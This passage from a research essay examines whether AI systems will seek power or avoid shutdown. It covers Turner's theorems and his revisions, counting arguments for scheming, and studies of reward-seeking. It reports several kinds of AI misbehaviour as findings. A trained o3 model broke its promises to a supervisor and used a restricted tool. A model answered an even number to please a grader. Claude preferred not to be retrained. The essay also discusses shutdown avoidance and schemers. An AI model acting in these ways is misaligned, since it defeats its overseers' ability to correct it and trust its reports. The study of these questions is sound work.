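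Russell's example refutes the article's main inference. Evolution may be one source of a drive to survive without being the only one, and a goal can give a machine a reason to survive even if it has no such drive. The example also shows a limit to Drexler's reassurance about bounded tasks. Fetching coffee is about as bounded as a task can be, but until the robot has done it, it still has a reason to disable the person. A deadline limits how much a machine can gain by resisting, but it may still gain something before the deadline.

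LeCun was also right that people choose what to reward, and Russell's robot is dangerous because nobody has penalised it for harming anyone. It is less clear that engineers can always repair an objective afterwards, since Soares and colleagues had shown that an agent may have reason to prevent the repair. Russell and LeCun were mostly answering different questions, because Russell showed what the best solution would be for a given reward, while LeCun was predicting which rewards competent engineers would choose.

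### Garfinkel's objections

Unlike most of the critics, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought AI safety was a very good field to work in. He first drew wide attention with a 2018 talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", which he gave to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. People were moving money and careers into AI safety because of arguments that he thought few people had examined properly. He explained his doubts at length in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

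Garfinkel's objection to the use of instrumental convergence is about probability. The classic argument is that most possible goals would lead a capable agent to do harmful things, so the agents people build will probably do them. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one arrangement has every window closed, yet nobody concludes that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. Likewise, most possible preferences about how to arrange the matter in a room require tearing the furniture apart, but people who enter rooms rarely want to do that. We can infer little from the share of possible designs that have some property unless we know how the actual design comes about. Engineers close aeroplane windows on purpose, and a training process may favour harmless goals in a similar way.

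This leaves open whether training does favour harmless goals. Garfinkel gave two reasons for hope. First, older writers had stressed that human preferences are too subtle to write down, but machine learning can already teach systems things that nobody can specify precisely, such as how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter. Second, he expected gradual progress, with many capable systems in use before any could do everything a person can, so serious safety problems would probably appear first as smaller failures. The second half of Christiano's argument partly answers the first point, because a policy that behaves well only to gain influence would pass the same tests as one with harmless goals.

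Garfinkel was no more satisfied with the newer arguments, though he found some of them more plausible. In 2020, many consisted of only a couple of recent blog posts, and he would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending on that basis alone. The broader case included more arguments than the old one, but each had so far been worked out less carefully.

One reply argued that he was attacking a position the classic theses did not need to support. It held that any argument for AI risk requires the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the eventual arrival of fast progress as premises, but that these should not be expected to establish a catastrophe by themselves. The argument also needs a reason to think that real development methods can produce dangerous goals, and that particular systems will have the kind of goals that lead to convergence. Early writers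 had sketched a rough picture and later ones filled it in, as happens in a new science.

Garfinkel largely agreed about the logic. He said he did not think either thesis was incorrect as traditionally stated, and that he had perhaps not stressed this enough. He objected that many presentations had treated the theses as nearly sufficient. Separately, he maintained that the premise of a sudden jump might be false, not just incomplete. In their long debate about an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had agreed that growth would become much faster, but disagreed about whether the change would be sudden and concentrated in one place.

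The reply goes too far in treating both theses as necessary for every argument about AI risk, since arguments about misuse and war require neither. It describes the views of Bostrom, who hedged his claims, more accurately than those of Omohundro, who made a claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system. Omohundro's claim is close to the inference that Garfinkel's example of aeroplane windows is meant to rebut.

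## Why did Alex Turner turn against his own power-seeking theorems?

Garfinkel objected that we can infer little about the agents people will actually build from the share of possible goals that would make an agent dangerous. Alex Turner had worked out that share more carefully than anyone. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, he proved that in many environments most reward functions make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. In 2024 he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into these theorems. His change of mind about convergent subgoals is the best documented, because he argued with his critics in public and later annotated his own replies.

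Turner has not withdrawn the proofs. He came to doubt that they describe the machines people train.

### What the theorems prove

In the autumn of 2019, LeCun and Zador dismissed the fear of power-seeking machines as a projection of human instincts. That December, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They published the finished version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Their co-author Rohin Shah had argued that coherence alone does not give a machine dangerous goals.

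Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In each of a finite number of states, the agent picks an action that determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future. Engineers normally fix the reward function and look for a good policy. Turner and colleagues instead fixed the environment, let the reward function vary, and asked what the optimal policies for most reward functions have in common.

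They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it with a quantity they wrote in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the total reward an agent can earn from state *s* if it acts optimally for the reward function *R*, and E is the average over many reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

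The main result depends on a symmetry. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings.

| Value of the ghost | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best ending |
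|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. In the other two, death has the highest value, and swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. Turner and colleagues compared this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, going right gets at least as many votes as going left, whichever reward function one starts from.

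The theorem about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state or loop of states where they end up matters. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, and most environments offer many other places to end up. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown, even though none of them includes a term for survival.

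An optimal policy does not have to seek power. Turner and colleagues described a small environment where one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of goals. Turner repeated the example in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and warned against assuming that optimal policies must seek power.

### A worked example

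Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off, which is one end state, or stay on and choose among *N* others. If the reward for each of the *N* + 1 end states is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/(*N* + 1), and the optimal policy avoids it with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 75% when *N* is 3 and 99% when *N* is 99. Staying on is usually optimal because it offers more end states that could be best, even if the agent has no dislike of being off.

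Now suppose that training gives 95% of agents a goal that ranks obeying a shutdown order above everything else, while the other 5% have random goals as before. The share that resists is 0.05 × *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 3.75% when *N* is 3 and 4.95% when *N* is 99, and stays below 5% however large *N* becomes. The theorem remains true, because most *possible* goals would still lead an agent to resist. But we can no longer use it to predict what most agents will do, because training has made some goals far more likely than others. Five per cent could still be an alarming failure rate for a powerful system. Researchers would have to study training to find out whether the true figure is 5% or 95%, because counting end states would barely help.

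Turner and colleagues noted that their word "most" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, though people may be more likely to specify some than others, and designers usually try to choose a good one. They added that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also wrote that the results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since criticized the work for this gap. The theorems therefore strongly support the usefulness claim, that some subgoals help with most final goals, at least for the environments they cover. The pursuit claim, that AI systems will actually pursue those subgoals, needs a further premise about which goals training produces.

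### Ngo's objection

While Turner was developing the theory, Richard Ngo told him in an online discussion that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". Ngo's example was the optimal policy for a human, which would be the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive success. A person who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, so we could learn nothing from them about how real people behave.

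Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so they ought to know what happens at the optimum. He conceded in a footnote that the convergence proofs cover only tabular algorithms, which store a separate value for every state, and that nobody uses those for serious problems. Ngo answered that such an optimal policy is a cheat sheet rather than a skill, though the two look alike in very simple cases. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, would not take over the world.

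They then argued about spherical cows, the physicist's joke about oversimplified models. Turner thought it was better to start with a spherical cow and add the missing details than to refuse to model cows. Ngo thought Turner had in effect given his cow infinite weight, so the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill but really predicted that it would swallow the hill and the space around it.

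Turner's best defence applied even to imperfect agents. Even an ordinary person can see that most goals go better if the agent stays on, he argued, so a superintelligent agent should see it too. He said we can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict which opening he will play. Turner also proposed measuring power by what a given imperfect algorithm would achieve, and the 2021 paper contains a similar definition.

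Ngo's final objection was that the goals a neural network tends to learn during training, and then acts on in new situations, may look nothing like a random sample of reward functions. Perhaps networks easily learn to follow rules and rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function might then do well without developing convergent subgoals. Turner agreed that this was an important part of the story, but he remained "highly skeptical" that his theory made anyone reason worse.

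Turner later added a note to one of his replies, saying that Ngo had been very right and that failing to listen "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He still thought the theorems were interesting when applied to a planning agent's internal goals, though not to optimal policies for a reward function. The note is undated, but his other writings suggest he wrote it in 2022 or soon afterwards. In a September 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he had already called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for designing a safe AI, but he drew this conclusion from his theorem about optimal policies. By the time he announced his paper with Tadepalli, which NeurIPS had accepted for its 2022 conference, he considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

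### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

In the 2022 paper, Turner repaired his own theory. He and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument requires a decision procedure that one can redirect by changing a setting, such as its utility function, but does not require an optimal agent.

Let *A* be a small set of outcomes, such as dying, and *B* a larger set, such as the outcomes still possible after surviving. A procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If *n* different rearrangements do this and never yield the same setting twice, then among the variants of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*. In the Pac-Man example, *n* is 2.

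Very different procedures meet this condition. Turner listed agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, and agents that accept any plan above some threshold of quality. Telling a machine to settle for a good enough plan therefore doesn't remove the tendency. Even an agent that picks an outcome at random will usually have to stay alive to bring it about. Picking *actions* at random is different, because it is like turning a steering wheel at random instead of driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man who always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, and Turner argued that a system that only imitates people isn't either.

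Turner and Tadepalli used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to connect retargetability to capability. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the game's first room, whichever items its designers reward, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. A better explorer might find a sword in another room. If it stays in the first room because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards will send it out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expected stronger training methods to produce more retargetable agents, and predicted that power-seeking would appear once agents became capable of it. They thought the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect mostly because they were not capable enough.

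The paper answers Ngo's complaint about optimality but not his complaint about goals. It shows that most settings of a retargetable procedure lead to power-seeking, but developers do not choose settings at random, and training may not turn the reward they choose into the goal they expect. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that different rewards would instil different internal goals, but they labelled this as speculation. They also named the cases that should cause no concern: an AI aligned with human interests, one that is not retargetable, and one that people can redirect only in its immediate actions, not in the outcomes it brings about.

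### What reward does to a network

In 2022 Turner also published an essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target, a thesis that became a slogan. Both of his papers had treated the reward function as the agent's goal. He now considered this a mistake, and said the paper on optimal policies had made it "super strongly".

The essay concerns a common family of methods called policy gradients. After the agent acts, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. The reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the adjustments strengthen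 whatever leads it to notice rubbish and pick it up. It may end up caring about tidiness without caring about the button.

Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward with the task unfinished over finishing the task and getting no reward. He argued that reinforcement learning would not usually produce agents motivated mainly by reward. Selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they will care about reward, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and few people care about fitness as such. Proofs that algorithms converge to the optimal policy don't guarantee this either, because they assume that the agent tries every action many times, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

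Suppose the tidy AI later works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the AI to press buttons and stop tidying up, so the AI has a reason to leave it alone. This is Bostrom's goal-content integrity, the subgoal of keeping one's final goals unchanged, and Turner explicitly appealed to instrumental convergence in making the argument. His collaborator Quintin Pope added that the AI would probably seek control of the button anyway, to prevent others from changing its values, and called this convergent power-seeking. The essay uses the idea of convergent subgoals while rejecting one account of where a machine's goals come from.

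Ngo thought Turner was broadly right but had greatly overstated his point, and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner believed. Another objection was that policy gradients are only one kind of reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong. The most plausible examples are programs such as AlphaZero, which search many moves ahead for a winning line. Turner accepted that the amount of search probably matters, but he doubted that even those programs pursue reward itself.

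If reward is not the goal, a theorem about most reward functions has to be connected to the goals that agents do learn. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind tried to make that connection in 2023. They considered all the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. They then considered a new situation where the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown. Training did not determine the value of the new outcomes, so their value varies across the goals in the set, and Turner's counting argument applies to these undetermined values. Under their simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

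Their result no longer relies on agents with arbitrary goals. But even if most goals that fit the training are harmful, it follows that the agent probably has a harmful one only if training doesn't strongly favour the harmless ones. If an agent learns a general habit of accepting shutdown and carries it into new situations, the argument fails for the same reason as in the worked example.

### Counting schemers

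By 2024 Turner had extended his criticism to much of the field. He reported that Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster had made him more optimistic, because he noticed that many of them were vague analogies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls reinforcement learning unpromising because it creates systems that seek to maximise a reward signal. Turner called this nonsense and pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback had since become one of the best tools for making language models behave well.

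Turner mainly objected to an argument, which Joe Carlsmith had laid out in a 2023 report, that training would probably produce schemers. According to the argument, a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well in training in order to pursue that goal later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore score well, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

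Turner adopted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who showed that the same kind of counting argument can lead to a false conclusion. Their example was a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has more than 430 million digits. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 examples. Almost every assignment that gets those examples right gets nearly all the other sums wrong. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but networks do learn to add new numbers. Training is much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit its data than others, and a count of functions leaves this out.

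Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that counting functions is invalid. By Turner's account, he said his own arguments had always counted something else. One candidate is the settings of a network's internal parameters. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and training may be more likely to find behaviour that more settings produce. The other candidate is the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule that gives shorter computer programs more weight. Turner answered that Hubinger agreed nobody understood the space of parameters well enough to do the calculation for settings, and that the Solomonoff prior had even less to do with neural networks.

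Belrose and Pope's example refutes the simple counting argument. Hubinger's versions avoid this problem because they allow for a preference among functions, but they depend on an estimate that neither side had, so the probability of scheming remains an open question. Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, only removing a reason to think it is hard. The same criticism applied to his own theorems, and he joked in a footnote that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments." He was perhaps too harsh on himself, since a retargetability theorem doesn't specify how likely each setting is, and it becomes a bad counting argument only when someone reads "most settings" as "probably".

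The essay's argument is narrower than its tone suggests. Turner was arguing against the idea that pretraining a model to predict text, then lightly training it on human feedback, would turn it into a schemer. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. Such training has since become routine at the leading companies, so his reassurance applies to less of what they build than it did in 2024.

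### What he still accepts and what he fears

Turner thinks that an agent which chooses actions for their effects on something it cares about, such as diamonds or paperclips, will by default have reasons to gain power. He has continued to call the 2022 theorems informative about such agents. He also favours testing models for scheming, and thinks governments could reasonably require decisive countermeasures if anyone observes an AI seeking power on its own. But he opposes laws that treat such power-seeking as probable. In September 2024 he added that he was no longer very pessimistic about technical alignment, and that most of his remaining worry was about misuse.

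His 2024 essay names four dangers:

- People may turn AI models into autonomous agents and instruct them to complete large-scale projects.
- Competition may push companies to automate economic decisions.
- Governments may misuse AI.
- Power and wealth may become concentrated in opaque automated systems and the people who own them.

Convergent subgoals could still matter for the first of these, since an agent with a large project has uses for money, computing power and continued operation, though in this case a person has given it the project. The other three could arise even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Turner has therefore limited the convergence argument to certain kinds of agent and ranked other dangers above it, without denying the thesis.

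### Do trained models seek reward?

Turner has also revised his claim about reward. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent would develop other values before it knew what reward was. In 2025 he acknowledged overlooking that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already represent it, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that representation. He now considers reward optimisers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one by itself. He would accept that he was wrong if a model chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

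He doesn't count ordinary reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Meinke (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A reward-seeker reasons about what would score well and acts on it, whether or not that leads to reward hacking. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves exactly as its developers intended.

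This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a well-meaning model and a reward-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

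gap = rate(grader wants *f*, the others want the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, the others want *f*)

Each rate is the share of answers that have feature *f*. A model that ignores everyone's preferences has a gap near zero, one that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the users or leaders has a negative gap. The documents give the other party the opposite preference because, if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too.

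Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices between other parties, including a fictional EU regulation that served as a control, changed much less.

They also tested honesty with a scenario in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish its task without that tool. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

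| Stage of the o3 run | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promises at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done. A simple attachment to finishing tasks can't explain that change.

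To check the method, the researchers trained one version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the one based on gpt-oss-120b, but changed far less in the other, a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

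These results count against the stronger form of Turner's 2022 claim, that reward is at most a secondary motive. Late in this run, the model's beliefs about the grader had a large effect on its behavior. It also gave up finishing the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which comes close to the first half of his test. In another example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But the experiments did not test whether a model would try to influence the reward signal itself, and they do not contradict his point that reward is not *by definition* an agent's goal.

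The measure also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and gain influence later. In the second case, reward-seeking is a convergent subgoal, and the model is close to the schemer that Turner doubted training would produce. A model that values approval for its own sake could still have a reason to seize control of the grading process, just as the chess robot has a reason to avoid being unplugged.

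The o3 finding may not hold for other models. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Researchers have begun to ask which features of training affect which traits a model develops. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it against several training pipelines and models.

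More varied reinforcement learning may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training, if the training is varied enough. To see why this might happen, suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training on a single task. A habit that suits the task and a general policy of working out what the grader will reward can each earn reward in all 1,000 rounds. If the rounds are instead split evenly across 100 tasks, each specialised habit helps in only ten rounds, while the general policy can still help in all 1,000.

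Turner had raised this possibility in 2022. He wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, but each specialised skill only occasionally. He did not expect this to be decisive, because training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks well.

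## How did language models change the argument?

The classic argument concerns a machine that has a goal from the moment someone switches it on, and the subgoals that would follow from that goal. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't start with a goal. Its developers first train it to predict text that people wrote, and only then train it to be useful. From 2022 onwards, this led several researchers to ask whether the classic argument applies to language models at all, and whether further training might make it apply.

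### Training by imitation

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage, called pre-training, developers show it an enormous amount of text and adjust it to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

loss = −log *p*(actual next token | preceding text)

A sentence such as "The cat sat down" provides several training examples. Given "The", the model should predict "cat"; given "The cat", it should predict "sat"; and so on.

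The text already exists, so nothing the model predicts can change the next exercise. Training therefore never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, whereas the chess robot's training or programming does. The loss also rewards accurate probabilities. If a tossed coin lands heads 70% of the time in a certain kind of story, the model does best by giving heads a probability of 70%, while a machine that earned a point for each correct guess would always guess heads. So pre-training teaches a model to reproduce the whole range of what people write, including their mistakes and half-hearted efforts.

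In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that it becomes more likely to give the replies they prefer. Developers of reasoning models add a large amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, often in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the answer. The model's own output now determines its score. The contrast with the chess robot is therefore sharpest at the end of pre-training and fades as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training.

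### Simulators

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who wrote as janus, gave people a vocabulary for this difference. Janus had noticed that alignment theory was mostly about agents, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, didn't behave like one. It would produce arguments for a position and then against it with equal skill, depending on the text it had to continue. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. On this view, a simulacrum can have goals even if the simulator has none. The laws of physics, similarly, govern both people, who have goals, and stones, which don't, but have no goals of their own.

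In *Janus' Simulators*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander retold one of the essay's examples. A user asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was continuing a text each time, first one about a question and then one about a clever machine.

Janus then reasoned that a model that really did *want* to predict text accurately would have reasons to make text more predictable, improve itself and prevent people from shutting it down. These are the usual convergent subgoals, and janus thought it would be very surprising to see them in GPT, because pre-training never scores the consequences of the model's output.

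The characters a model simulates can have convergent subgoals even when the simulator has none. Janus adapted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to predictors, arguing that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, as skilfully as its own abilities allow. If the prompt describes a smuggler who has to get radioactive material across several guarded borders, the model will plan the bribes and the visas. Those plans have real effects if someone connects the model to a bank account. Janus still found the theoretical case that agents are dangerous compelling, but the essay limits the kinds of system that case applies to. The essay's argument is strongest for models that have had no post-training.

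### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, extended this picture to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, which are characters with typical values and habits, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They don't claim the idea as their own and trace it to janus and others.

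From this, one can predict that training on a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to give the number of US states as 38, as a nineteenth-century writer might. In another experiment, they trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code leads to broadly hostile behaviour.

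The Assistant sometimes seems to inherit too much from the humans it is modeled on. Anthropic's short summary *The persona selection model* describes how Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

The paperclip maximiser has also appeared in a language model's output. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. They think the model produced this answer because AI characters in its training text often have that goal. The episode is good evidence of imitation, but not of whether capable machines converge on the same subgoals.

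Activity inside the networks provides further support. Researchers found a pattern that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise patterns left over from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

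If the persona model is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and developers can reduce it by giving the model better characters to imitate. But human characters usually want to go on living. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being turned off, and they suggest adding stories about AIs that are to the training data. They also reason that because Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will prefer not to be retrained to answer them. Bostrom called this subgoal goal-content integrity, but they derive it from a character's values, without mentioning a maximiser. The persona model is therefore a different reason to expect some convergent subgoals, and their strength would depend on which character training selects.

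Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. They describe several possibilities.

| View | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the model simulates | Understanding the Assistant is enough to predict the system |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple learned mechanism that switches between them | The system might pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged, that no character has |
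| Actor | Another human-like character who is playing the Assistant | The actor might distort the role for its own purposes |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | A helpful Assistant might turn bad because the plot leads there |
| Shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction wearing a friendly mask | The network itself, which has alien goals | The network might drop the Assistant and pursue those goals |

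Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting of a chat, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. A monster with its own plans would presumably not do that. In another test, however, Claude's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The text described a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict the user's next word, and gave a probability of 88% to the side of the coin that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcomes that led to tasks it preferred, while the model's pre-trained version stayed near 50%.

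Reinforcement learning can also create goal-directed behaviour without any human character to copy, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could make the persona model less accurate, although they saw no sign of this in 2025, when developers increased it substantially. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 showed a growing tendency to side with the grader. This fits both the persona model and the view that reinforcement learning creates goals without a persona, since a human-like character can also be eager to please a grader.

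The post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a related worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI). A model that grows into a superintelligence will have no examples of kind, superintelligent beings to imitate, so something other than imitation will have to shape its values as it develops. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no such examples either, which is true but only means that they would face the same difficulty.

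### Away from the paperclip maximiser, and perhaps back

By May 2025 this line of thought had led to a direct challenge to the classic argument in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay that Peter Salib co-wrote. The essay separates a modest reading of orthogonality, that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, from a stronger one, that we should treat a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Imitation undermines the stronger reading, because a system that learns from human writing will tend to pick up roughly human goals. This illustrates Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows.

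The essay also argues that models have become excellent reasoners without becoming maximisers of any kind. Because it is hard to imagine one of them counting and recounting a pile of paperclips while it consumes the world, the essay concludes that this "seems to refute" the concern about instrumental convergence. That conclusion is too strong. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that pursue final goals, so a system that maximises nothing can't be a counterexample to it. The observation does count against Omohundro's broader claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system, although he could reply that these models weren't yet powerful enough.

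Salib had also questioned the subgoal of self-improvement. In 2024 he argued that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful version of itself, because it could not be sure that the new version would share its goals. Two of Bostrom's subgoals would then conflict, since a system that wanted to keep its goals intact would have a reason not to improve itself. This obstacle is more serious for neural networks, which lack the clear model of their own workings that Omohundro had assumed a self-improving machine would have.

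The essay's main warning is about reasoning models. They are trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, which resembles the training of AlphaZero, a system that found strategies human players sometimes can't understand. If imitation pushed the first language models towards human-like behaviour, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction." Turner would add that rewarding a system for correct answers need not make it want reward. Even so, such training favours any method that produces correct answers, whether or not it is human-like.

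The AI Frontiers essay does not treat human-like goals as safe either. People compete for scarce resources, and the results range from petty crime to world war. The essay proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems basic rights to own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that they gain more from cooperation than from violence. It still describes a conflict over resources, but between parties with ordinary goals.

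### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, is now the chief executive of Anthropic. On 26 January 2026 he published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think at least ten times as fast as a person. He believes that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, so the danger depends on whether it would choose to.

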